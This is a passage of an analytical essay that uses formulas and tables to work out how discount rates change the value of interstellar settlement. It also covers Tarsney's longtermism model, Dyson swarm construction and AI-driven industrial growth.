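| δ per year | Ships at 1% of light speed | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58 | 58,000 | 7.2 million |
| 1% | 0.058 | 58 | 7,200 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 0.46 | 58 |
| 7% | 0.0002 | 0.17 | 21 |

These figures count every star as equal to the Sun. Measured by power, the larger figures would be somewhat lower, since the Galaxy's average star emits 0.4 to 1 times as much power as the Sun. In the post's own case, with light-speed ships and a 6.9% rate, the ratio is about 170, which is far below 50,000 but still high enough to contradict the claim that an agent can ignore expansion.

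At discount rates of 1% or less, stars beyond the Sun account for most of the total value unless ships are very slow. At 5% or 7%, those stars are worth tens of Suns if ships travel at half the speed of light, but less than one Sun if they travel at a tenth of it.

### Where the smooth density fails

The formula spreads the stars evenly through space, which is wrong at both ends of the table.

When v/δ is only a few light-years, the sum depends on the actual positions of a handful of stars. At the threshold of 0.39v, half the value lies within about 6.9 light-years, where the formula gives only three stars. Adding up e^(−δL/v) for the known nearby stars gives 1.3 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to about 0.42v. Over 40% of that sum comes from the three stars of Alpha Centauri, which happen to be close by. Weighting each star by its visible light also gives a total of about 1.3, but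 then about 60% of it comes from Sirius, which is over 20 times as luminous as the Sun.

The formula fails for slow ships because it counts fractions of a star as reached from the first day. At 1% of light speed, the first ship takes 425 years to reach the nearest star. With a 5% discount rate, the formula gives the other stars a value of one part in 2,200 of the Sun's stream, but the real stars are worth about one part in 750 million. The 7% entry in the same column is even further off. At 10% of light speed, the errors are modest. With a 5% discount rate, the formula gives 0.46 of the Sun's stream, and the real stars are worth 0.59.

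At low discount rates, the formula fails because the Galaxy's disc is thin. *The Photo-Astrometric Vertical Tracer Density of the Milky Way II* (2021) finds that the density of the thin disc falls by a factor of e for every 260 parsecs of height, about 850 light-years, a little less than the 990 light-years in the estimate used earlier. If the density falls off with height h in this way and the Sun lies in the middle, the sum over all stars still has an exact answer. It is the smooth result multiplied by

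(1 + a/2)/(1 + a)², where a = v/(δh)

At a discount rate of 0.1%, this lowers the ratio for ships at 10% of light speed from 58,000 to about 50,000. For ships at 50%, it lowers the ratio from 7.2 million to between 3.7 and 4.0 million, depending on which height is right. At 1% and above, the correction is less than 10% for every speed in the table.

For still lower rates, a becomes large and the factor approaches 1/(2a). The ratio then grows as (v/δ)² instead of (v/δ)³, so another tenfold cut in δ makes the other stars worth about a hundred times as much relative to the Sun. This scaling holds until the edge of the disc begins to limit the growth.

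### The cost of launching late

All of these sums start the clock at launch. If ships leave D years from now, a civilization has nothing from other stars until then, and afterward has in year t what it would otherwise have had in year t − D. Substituting s = t − D gives

∫(t − D)³e^(−δt)dt = e^(−δD)∫s³e^(−δs)ds = e^(−δD)·6/δ⁴

where the first integral starts at D and the others at 0. A delay therefore multiplies the whole value of expansion by e^(−δD), whatever the shape of the growth after launch. The disc correction and the positions of the nearest stars make no difference to this factor.

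| δ per year | Value left after a 100-year delay | After a 300-year delay | Longest delay worth accepting to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 2,080 years |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 208 years |
| 5% | 1 in 148 | 1 in 3.3 million | 42 years |
| 7% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 30 years |

Without discounting, delay hardly matters. Ord estimated that each year of waiting puts one five-billionth of the galaxies permanently out of reach. At a discount rate of 1%, a year of waiting loses 1% of the value, which is a proportion 50 million times as large. A welfare-maximizer that doesn't discount could therefore prepare for a million years with little loss. At a 1% discount rate, a delay of 69 years loses half the value of expansion.

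Delay can still pay if it makes ships faster. The value of cubic expansion is proportional to v³, so waiting d years to raise the speed from v₁ to v₂ is worthwhile if

d < 3 ln(v₂/v₁)/δ

The last column of the table applies this to a doubling of speed, which multiplies the value by eight. The discount weight falls by the same factor in three half-lives, so that is the limit. In the thin-disc case, where value grows as v², the limit is two half-lives.

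Any fixed delay between arrival and use has the same effect as a late launch. Sandberg allows 40 years to start using a new system's resources. If each ship comes straight from the solar system, this delay reduces the value by 4% at a discount rate of 0.1%, by a third at 1% and by 94% at 7%.

The ratios in the previous table determine how long expansion can be delayed before all the other stars are worth no more than the Sun's stream. This delay is the natural logarithm of the ratio, divided by δ. For ships at a tenth of light speed, it is about 10,800 years at a discount rate of 0.1% and 400 years at 1%. At 5%, the stars those ships reach are worth less than the Sun's stream even if the ships leave today. Ships at half of light speed would have to leave within about 80 years for the stars they reach to be worth more.

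## A published model of space settlement with exponential decay

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), uses a model with cubic growth and exponential decay to compare two ways of spending $1 million. A public health program would add about 10,000 years of healthy life in the near future. Pandemic research would very slightly raise the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years and goes on to settle space. The decay comes from the chance that some later event cancels the benefit, not from giving later welfare less weight.

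### The equation and its inputs

The expected value of the pandemic research is

p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ·n(s(t − tₗ))]·e^(−rt) dt

where t = 0 is a thousand years from now, the integral runs to a final date t_f, and n(x) is the number of stars within x light-years of Earth.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that civilization survives the next 1,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
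| vₑ | Welfare on Earth per year | 6 billion healthy life-years |
| vₛ | Welfare per settled star per year | 300 million healthy life-years |
| s | Speed of settlement | 10% of light speed |
| tₗ | Start of settlement | 0 (1,000 years from now) |
| n(x) | Stars within reach | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic light-year out to 130,000 light-years, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond |
| t_f | End of the period | 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out |
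| r | Yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit | Left open |

Tarsney intends most of these values to be unfavorable to the research. For p, he supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance of surviving would rise by one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over that time. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of that total, so p is two trillionths of 1%, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

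The events behind r are what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, and they come in two kinds. A catastrophe could destroy the civilization that the research helped to save. Alternatively, if humanity has died out, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and fill the gap. Either way, the state of the world no longer depends on whether humanity survived the first thousand years, and the research stops making a difference. If such events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt), so r works like a discount rate, as any constant hazard rate does. (Tarsney's r has nothing to do with the r in the Ramsey rule.)

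Unlike a pure time preference rate, r depends on the project. Tarsney expects it to be higher for attempts to reform institutions or values, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. r also does not reduce the health program's value, and it only starts to apply in year 1,000.

### Results

The research beats the health program only if r is below about 0.000135 a year, equivalent to a 1.3% chance of a nullifying event per century.

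| r per year | Value of the research, as a multiple of the health program | Peak year, counted from year 1,000 | 99% of the value by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0 | 542 |
| 0.001 | 0.00034 | 2,975 | 9,997 |
| 0.000135 | 1 | 22,221 | 74,407 |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 30,000 | 100,451 |
| 0.00001 | 33,000 | 300,000 | About 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 47 million | 1.3 million | 5.6 million |

In the middle rows, the peak comes at about 3/r and the 99% point at about 10/r, as expected for cubic growth. In the top row, Earth supplies nearly all the value, because it takes 20 settled stars to match Earth's value and the model's ships need about 600 years to reach that many. In the bottom row, growth nearly stops after 1.3 million years, when the ships have covered the whole Galaxy.

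Tarsney considers 0.000135 toward the high end of plausible values for r, but he is confident only that r is below 0.01. He sees no clear reason to exclude values as low as 10⁻²⁰.

If humanity never leaves Earth, the second term in the brackets is zero and the value is p·vₑ/r, apart from a small correction for the end of the period, which Tarsney brings forward to 500 million years from now. The threshold falls by a factor of about 11,000, to about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could exceed this by itself.

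### How much depends on the inputs

Near the threshold, Earth contributes almost nothing and the ships are still well inside the Galaxy. The general result for cubic growth then reduces the model to

value = p × vₛ × (4/3)πd·s³ × 6/r⁴

where d is the density of stars. Setting this equal to the health program's 10,000 life-years makes the threshold proportional to the fourth root of p, vₛ and d. Multiplying any one of them by ten raises the threshold by a factor of only 1.8. Speed matters more because it enters as a cube, and ships ten times as fast raise the threshold by a factor of 5.6.

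The value of d is much too low for the period that matters. Tarsney divides 200 billion stars by the volume of a sphere 130,000 light-years in radius, but most of that sphere is empty because the Galaxy is a thin disc. The density near the Sun, based on the Gaia count, is about 100 times higher. With that density and the earlier correction for the thin disc, the threshold becomes about 0.0004, three times Tarsney's figure. Tarsney acknowledges the bias and notes that it is partly offset because every star in the model produces its full welfare as soon as ships arrive.

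Tarsney also cites a much higher estimate of p, 10⁻⁷ for $1 million, based on Todd's claim that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The fourth-root rule then fails, and space settlement becomes almost irrelevant to the comparison, because Earth alone is worth enough to put the threshold at 6% a year.

The speed could also be far too high. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) points out that settlers have little reason to leave a new planet before they fill it. He allows each colony a thousand years to mature before it sends ships to the next star, five light-years away. That slows expansion to 0.5% of light speed and lowers the threshold to 0.0000145. Using Tarsney's star densities gives almost the same threshold, 0.0000143. Thorstad says that at Tarsney's original threshold the health program would now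 be 500 times as valuable as the research, but the equation gives about 4,700 times. Probes sent directly from the solar system, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, would avoid the delay.

| Change to the model | Threshold for r, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000135 |
| Settlement starts 500 years later | 0.000133 |
| Settlement at 0.5% of light speed | 0.0000145 |
| Local star density in a thin disc | 0.0004 |
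| p = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0012 |
| p = 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 |
| No settlement | 0.000000012 |

Welfare per star is the largest uncertainty. The figure of 300 million people assumes humans living on planets. Tarsney also describes a scenario in which a Dyson swarm around each star powers computers running simulated minds, and uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ happy lives per star at any one time. Tarsney measures value in units of 10,000 healthy life-years and enters this estimate as 10²⁰ units a year. That looks like a slip, since 10²⁵ divided by 10,000 is 10²¹.

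Even with the lower figure, the threshold for r rises to 1.03 a year, equivalent to a 64% chance of a nullifying event every year. This number has no physical meaning, because at that rate the value would peak three years after launch, when the ships had gone 0.3 light-years and, by the formula, had reached two millionths of a star. Counting only the three stars of Alpha Centauri, from the date ships would arrive, still gives a threshold of nearly 40% a year. So with Dyson swarms, the research is the better option at any value of r that Tarsney considers plausible.

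### Discounting from today

These thresholds are so generous partly because the decay starts in year 1,000. In a 2022 critique, Anjay Friedman, Bryce Woodworth and Chris Lonsberry object that the model effectively assumes nothing can cancel the research's effect for a thousand years. This objection is only partly right for a hazard rate, because Tarsney defines p as the change in the chance of surviving until year 1,000, which should already reflect every danger before then. The critics can fairly question whether an estimate based on hours of labor reflects those dangers.

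The starting date is wrong for pure time preference, because an agent that discounts welfare does so from the present. Replacing r with δ and counting from today multiplies the value of the research by e^(−1000δ). In the version with 300 million people per star, this lowers the threshold only slightly, from 0.0135% to 0.013% a year. The new threshold is far below the 0.1% in the Stern Review and below the philosophers' median of 0.075%, so almost anyone who discounts welfare at all would choose the health program.

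With Tarsney's value for Dyson swarms, the two programs are equally good when

e^(−1000δ) × 1.1/δ⁴ = 1

The research and the health program are worth the same when δ ≈ 1.65% a year. At that rate, a year's welfare a thousand years from now has a weight of about 1 in 15 million, which cancels the other factor of about 15 million. At a discount rate of 1%, the research is worth about 5,000 times as much as the health program. At 5%, it is worth less than a trillionth as much.

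| Assumptions, discounting from today | Break-even δ per year |
|---|---|
| 300 million people per star | 0.013% |
| Dyson swarms, Tarsney's value | 1.65% |
| Dyson swarms, 10²¹ units per star | 1.84% |
| The same, with the Gaia star density | 2.2% |

The 1.65% figure relies on an averaged star density that is too low near the Sun. The value peaks about 180 years after launch, when ships are 18 light-years out, and the model counts only half a star within that distance, when there are over 50. Correcting the density would have a limited effect, because a hundredfold change in the payoff moves the threshold by only about 0.4 percentage points. Giving the Sun its own swarm from year 1,000 leaves the last row at 2.2%, and spreading the health program's benefits over 30 years raises the thresholds by about 0.02 percentage points.

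The thousand-year wait matters much more. If expansion began 500 years from now instead, with a swarm already around the Sun, the threshold would be about 4%. In Tarsney's original model, by contrast, 500 years made almost no difference to the result for r. A 500-year delay reduces the value only slightly when the decay rate is around 0.01% a year, but at 2% a year it cuts the value by a factor of 22,000.

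A break-even rate of around 2% is above most of the rates that specialists recommend for welfare. An agent that accepts the Dyson-swarm figure and discounts at 0.5% or 1% would therefore choose the research, even though it changes the chance of survival by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney is uneasy about letting such tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs settle a decision, even without discounting. The higher estimate of p, 10⁻⁷, avoids this problem if the catastrophe would otherwise come soon, because the ordinary welfare of people on Earth over the next few decades is then enough to justify the research at any δ below about 6%. Friedman and colleagues similarly note that someone worried about extinction in the coming decades doesn't need to appeal to what happens in a thousand years.

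They also object that welfare per star could be negative, for instance if settlers took factory farming with them or ran simulations full of suffering. Tarsney's calculations with Dyson swarms exclude such cases by assumption. If average welfare per star were negative, expansion would do harm, and a lower discount rate would give that harm more weight.

### Whether cubic growth is realistic

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* mainly disputes the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value even if the risk of extinction is high. An appendix gives three reasons to doubt cubic growth. Demographers expect the human population to shrink, and people no longer have as many children as their resources allow. A spacefaring population would have to be unusually intent on expansion to set out in every direction and keep going for centuries. The expansion would also have to begin soon to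 add much to the value of preventing extinction today.

Thorstad develops the demographic argument in the later paper. World population is forecast to peak before 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, a projection by Geruso and Spears implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In Tarsney's model, at the threshold value of r, population peaks at 300 trillion people spread across about a million stars. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that in standard population models it is not. As Thorstad describes their work, a large war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction.

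This is a serious objection to the figure of 300 million people per star. It applies much less to Dyson swarms, because forecasts of family size do not apply to minds that can be copied. Thorstad sets digital minds aside partly for this reason. But those minds account for the whole difference between a break-even rate of 0.013% and one of about 2%, so the objection has little effect on the case that matters most to a discounting agent.

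Tarsney replies that there is a motive to expand because more resources help with almost any goal, so settlement is likely if it is feasible. The argument doesn't depend on settlement being likely, though. If the chance that settlement ever happens is only one in a thousand, the original threshold for r falls from 0.000135 to 0.000024, and the break-even δ with Dyson swarms and the Gaia density falls from 2.2% to about 1.7%.

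Thorstad's point about timing is the strongest of the three for an agent that discounts. Tarsney's model assumes no settlement for a thousand years, so it does not depend on cubic growth in the coming centuries. But for an agent with a δ of 5%, cubic growth matters much only if it happens in those centuries, because the agent gives almost no weight to anything later.

Thorstad also considers the case where cubic growth starts immediately, so that the Nth century from now is worth N³ times the present one. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 60 times the welfare of the present century. At a risk of 2% the same cut is worth about 73,500 times, and at 0.2% about 75 million times. Thorstad concludes that a high risk of extinction can take the place of pure time preference for people who reject the latter. But a risk of 20% a century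 is equivalent to a discount rate of only 0.22% a year, less than half the median economist's δ.

Several critics reply that the risk would not stay constant. Matthew Rendall argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that humanity, like other species, is more likely to survive if it is widely distributed. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in ten thousand per century, compared with one in six for all risks. A settlement on Mars would offer little protection from an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI. Thorstad grants that people spread over many light-years might be safer, since a threat would take years to reach them, but settlement on that scale is many millennia away. If he is right, r could stay high during the early centuries and fall only later.

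A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, gave a different reason for thinking polynomial growth was the wrong model. A civilization bent on acquiring resources would grow extremely fast and then run out of room, so its value would follow an S-shaped curve. The commenter added that, measured by energy, a later century could be worth more than a billion times as much as the present one. Thorstad replied that he had not considered such a curve, and that a huge potential gain counts for little if the chance of reaching it is small enough. The Sun puts out about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so this kind of growth could begin long before any ship reached another star.

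## Exponential industrial growth against a constant discount rate

The yearly rate of cubic growth, 3/t, keeps falling, so it eventually drops below any constant discount rate δ. Industry that builds copies of itself can grow faster than the discount rate for a while. If factories, mines and power plants all help to make more of the same, resources grow by a constant proportion g each year, and discounted welfare grows as e^((g−δ)t). While g exceeds δ, each year adds more discounted welfare than the one before. This continues until the industry runs out of something it needs, so the total value depends on how large the industry gets and how soon.

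### What a limit is worth

Take today's yearly welfare as one unit, and suppose that welfare rises in proportion to resources. Resources grow at g until they are N times today's, then stay level. They reach the limit when e^(gT) = N, which gives

T = ln N / g

From then on, the civilization gets N units of welfare a year. Discounted to the present, that level stream is worth N·e^(−δT)/δ. Substituting for T turns e^(−δT) into N^(−δ/g), so the level period is worth

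N^(1−δ/g) × 1/δ

The status quo stream is worth 1/δ, so the level period is worth N^(1−δ/g) times as much. If δ is a tenth of g, the exponent is 0.9, and a millionfold increase in resources makes the level period worth about 250,000 times as much as the status quo stream. If δ equals g, the exponent is zero, and the two are worth the same however large N is. If δ is greater than g, a higher limit makes the level period worth less, because the longer wait reduces its value by more than the extra resources increase it.

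The years of growth have some value too. If people consume all the welfare that the growing resources could provide, those years are worth

∫e^((g−δ)t)dt = (N^(1−δ/g) − 1)/(g − δ)

with the integral running from 0 to T. For δ below g and a large N, this is a share δ/g of the combined value of both periods. It is an upper bound, since an economy that reinvests its output to grow has less left to consume. Leaving the growth years out therefore makes little difference when growth is much faster than discounting. When δ is above g, they supply most of the value, but the total is then modest. With 3% growth and a 5% discount rate, it approaches 2.5 status quo streams.

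The growth doesn't have to be steady, because only the arrival date T affects the value of the level period, and g can stand for the average rate. If growth comes in two stages, each multiplies the final value by its own factor:

N₁^(1−δ/g₁) × N₂^(1−δ/g₂)

A stage that grows at a rate below δ has a factor below 1. Waiting D years before growth starts multiplies the total discounted value by e^(−δD), as a delayed interstellar launch does.

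### From present power use to the Sun's full output

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A civilization that captured all of it would have about 2 × 10¹³ times the power humanity uses now, which is an increase of about 44 doublings.

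The table gives the value of the level period, when the civilization has the Sun's full output, as a multiple of the value of the status quo stream.

| Growth rate (g) | Years to reach the limit | δ = 1% | δ = 5% | δ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,021 | 740 million | 1 in 740 million | 1 in 2 × 10⁷⁵ |
| 30% | 102 | 7.2 trillion | 120 billion | 27,000 |
| One doubling a year (69%) | 44 | 13 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 2.9 billion |

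At 3% growth, the Sun's output is worth an enormous amount at a 1% discount rate and practically nothing at 5%. At 30% growth, even an agent with a 20% discount rate, far above anything economists recommend for welfare, should value the level period at 27,000 times the status quo stream.

If industry doubles every year instead of growing by 30%, the value rises by less than a factor of two at a 1% discount rate, but by a factor of about 100,000 at 20%. Impatient agents therefore gain the most, proportionally, from fast industrial growth. They also get the value sooner. With yearly doublings and a 5% discount rate, half the level period's value arrives by year 58 and 99% by year 136. At a 20% discount rate, half arrives by year 48 and 99% by year 67.

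The swarm would thus have to last for decades or centuries after completion, not for the life of the Sun, but even that would take constant work. *Dust to Dust* (2026), a study of what abandoned megastructures would leave behind, finds that collisions would destroy a full, unsteered swarm on random orbits almost at once. A sparse swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would last about a million years. *Ground to Dust* (2025) explains that collisions become harder to avoid as elements get larger or more numerous, and a Dyson swarm needs enough of them to surround the star. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) suggests that the need for active guidance, together with asteroid impacts, could make a swarm infeasible to maintain over long periods.

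If the swarm has a constant yearly chance h of failing permanently, the value of the level period is multiplied by δ/(δ + h). A 1% yearly chance of failure reduces the value by half at a discount rate of 1%, by a sixth at 5% and by less than a twentieth at 20%.

### How fast a Dyson swarm could be built

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that automated machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days. The material would become thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. The mirrors would sit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Spreading half the planet's mass over a sphere of that radius gives 3.9 kilograms per square meter, enough for a layer of iron half a millimeter thick.

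The project starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. Their power drives machines that mine rock and throw it into space, where other machines turn it into collectors that beam more power back. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that

- a third of the sunlight becomes usable power
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet
- half the material is suitable for collectors
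- each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit.

Most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years. The final batch still needs five years of processing, so the complete swarm would take about 36 years.

On these figures, a square kilometer of collectors can lift enough material in one year for about 135 more. Energy is so plentiful that the five-year wait does most to limit growth. If each kilogram always takes as much energy to lift as the first, the growth rate solves

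g·e^(5g) = 135

which gives about 98% a year. Cutting the power for lifting to a tenth lowers this only to 62%. Lengthening the wait to 50 years lowers it to 14%. Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works. For an agent with a 1% discount rate, that is right. For one with a 20% rate, a 50-year wait between mining and power would make the whole project a poor investment.

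Starting later lowers the value of the level period but still leaves it far above that of the status quo. If the work begins 50 years from now, takes 36 years and yields a third of the Sun's output, the level period is worth 90 billion status quo streams at a discount rate of 5% and about 230,000 at 20%.

Armstrong and Sandberg concede several difficulties, such as cooling Mercury's hot core during disassembly and finding good orbits once space near the Sun is crowded. They think a major government could set up a small mining operation there with today's technology, at great cost. Their timetable depends on a fully automated version that also builds its own machinery, and no such industry exists even on Earth.

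Other estimates of construction time range from decades to millennia, partly because they refer to different projects. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes building collectors on Mars and estimates about 50 years from the first spacecraft to a swarm that could power the Earth. That swarm would supply only about as much power as humanity already uses, so nearly all of the 44 doublings would remain. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for waste heat from alien swarms, estimates that construction would take much longer than 1,000 years and notes that cathedrals and the Great Wall of China took between 100 and 1,000. The comparison leaves out the feedback behind the shorter estimates, because finished walls don't help to build more walls. The same study reports the physicist Freeman Dyson's reasoning that growth of about 1% a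 year would reach the necessary scale in 3,000 to 4,000 years, and the formula for T gives 3,060 years.

None of these estimates is a full engineering study. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult a Dyson sphere would be to build. It describes Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation as a rare attempt, and treats the fast reproduction of fruit flies, a common analogy, as weak evidence about machines. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 46 forecasters gave a 0.3% chance in response to will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the work humans do. That forecast is about a quick start, which isn't necessary for most discount rates.

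### Whether automated industry could double every year

Building a swarm would first require a large industry, and the best-documented growth estimates are for industry on Earth. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that physical output could double about once a year if AI and robots replaced human workers. Extra factories are of little use today without extra people to staff them, but an automated economy could manufacture its own workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its cost in about six weeks.

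The calculations appear in a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. They use the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Let x list the output of each industry. The matrix A gives the materials and services that each unit of output uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the stock of equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything,

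x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The maximum growth rate is the g for which this equation has a solution with no negative outputs. Growing at this rate requires no new technology beyond the automation of labor.

The first two columns below show how the estimate changes as the series adds each cost, assuming factories run around the clock with realistic downtime. The last two columns apply each rate to all 44 doublings.

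| Costs included so far | Growth rate | Years to the Sun's full output | Level period at δ = 20%, in status quo streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labor is free | 85% | 36 | 15 billion |
| Robots and computers | 79% | 39 | 8.6 billion |
| Mining and fuel costs double | 70% | 44 | 3.2 billion |
| Construction and delivery delays | 59% | 52 | 620 million |
| Consumption | 32% | 96 | 97,000 |

Consumption makes the largest difference, but its size is the least certain because it depends on how much people choose to reinvest. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high.

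The last two columns extrapolate far beyond the data. All the sunlight that strikes the Earth is about 9,000 times present power use, or 13 doublings, so the remaining 31 would have to happen in space, where there is no economy to measure. Waste heat could force growth into space earlier. Energy from reactors or fuel ends up as heat, and after six doublings that heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C before any feedbacks. Solar power largely avoids this problem if it uses sunlight that would have heated the ground anyway.

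If growth slowed sharply in space, an impatient agent would place little value on eventually reaching the Sun's full output. Suppose industrial output doubles every year until it uses as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, then grows at 3% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, stopping at the first limit gives a period of constant output worth 4,700 status quo streams, while the later period of constant output, at the Sun's full power, is worth 0.3% of one stream. An agent with that discount rate has reason to want a Dyson swarm only if industry in space can also grow faster than 5% a year.

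Growth could also be faster than the table shows. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. An economy that runs on solar panels with a payback time of ten days cannot grow by more than a tenth each day, even if building everything else takes no energy. Ordinary panels have a payback time of about a year, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive for decades outdoors. Panels designed to last one year could let the power supply double within ten days to a month, even after allowing for factories and transport. Chips, robots and other complex machinery might well take longer, which would slow the whole economy.

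Actual robot production is growing much more slowly. Denain and Rivière (2026) find in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that output doubles about every three years, averaged across humanoids, robotic arms, drones and other types. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and over two years in most Western countries. The supply of precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year.

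Higher demand can speed up production growth. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War's surge in orders and 2.8-fold a year afterward. However, wartime planners could take workers and metal from the rest of the economy, which isn't possible when the whole economy is growing. Denain and Rivière's forecasts also assume human managers and workers, and mostly exclude robots building robots. Their figures are better evidence about the first few years than about the growth rate afterward.

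Binder's own model of the transition also starts slowly. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. A five-year delay at the start reduces the value to an agent by 5% at a discount rate of 1% and by 63% at 20%.

### The case for slower growth

Many economists expect nothing like this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the most developed reason, which they call weak links. They treat production as a combination of tasks that cannot easily replace one another:

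Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. The number σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. When σ is below 1, total output cannot exceed the output of any single task, however much the other tasks produce. If people still have to do one of the tasks, their slow improvement at it limits the growth of total output.

When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American data, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. At a constant 2.5%, reaching the Sun's full output takes 1,225 years. The level period that follows is then worth 96 million times the status quo stream at a discount rate of 1%, but only one 20-trillionth of it at 5%.

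In their other scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth still accelerates slowly at first, but income becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* objects that physical limits will prevent such infinities in simplified models of AI progress. But if the scenario held until the economy reached such a limit, it would get there in a few decades, about as soon as with Binder's yearly doublings. So the two sides disagree less about what follows full automation than about whether and when it happens. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the dispute mainly to weak links.

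Forecasts differ widely on when growth will speed up. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier. If those rates continued until the economy used the Sun's full output, an agent with a 5% discount rate would value the level period at 150 million status quo streams with 13% growth and 120 billion with 30% growth. An agent with a 20% discount rate would value it at almost nothing with 13% growth and 27,000 streams with 30% growth.

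*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI raises productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%, because many tasks are hard for machines to learn. Binder objects that such forecasts assume AI keeps its 2023 abilities, and AI's progress since then supports him. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives a more durable reason to doubt fast growth: people may always have to check the machines' work. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% done by people could limit the rest.

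Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then AI will probably have learned the last tasks. Almost all of the value depends on AI learning those tasks. Twenty-fold growth is little more than four of the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's full output, and the 100-fold growth possible with 99% automation is fewer than seven. If growth stopped for good at 20-fold, then at one doubling a year and a 5% discount rate, the constant output that followed would be worth 16 status quo streams. At 100-fold it would be worth 72, compared with 2.2 trillion at the Sun's full output.

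Physical work could be a permanent weak link. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows formally that human labor can remain necessary even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. With limited computing power, a large but finite cost is enough. An infinite cost is hard to believe for tasks that human bodies already perform. Binder points out that remotely controlled manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, so the missing part was a competent controller. A large finite cost is more plausible, and it would slow growth instead of preventing it. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive reduces the 79% in the table above to 46%.

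Computer chips could also limit growth, although a commenter on *AI industrial takeoff*, the LessWrong version of the series' first part, who had expected cutting-edge chips to be the main bottleneck, thought on reflection that they were unlikely to prevent fast growth. Oil is a stronger constraint than chips, and a much stronger one than metals, because building an economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power and batteries would reduce growth from 79% to 45% a year, and switching to nuclear power would reduce it to 50%.

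Governments might refuse to allow an industrial explosion. Binder thinks regulation can slow one but is unlikely to stop it, since a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that didn't. Binder also considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But an agent with a 20% discount rate loses 45% of the value to a three-year delay and 98% to a twenty-year one.

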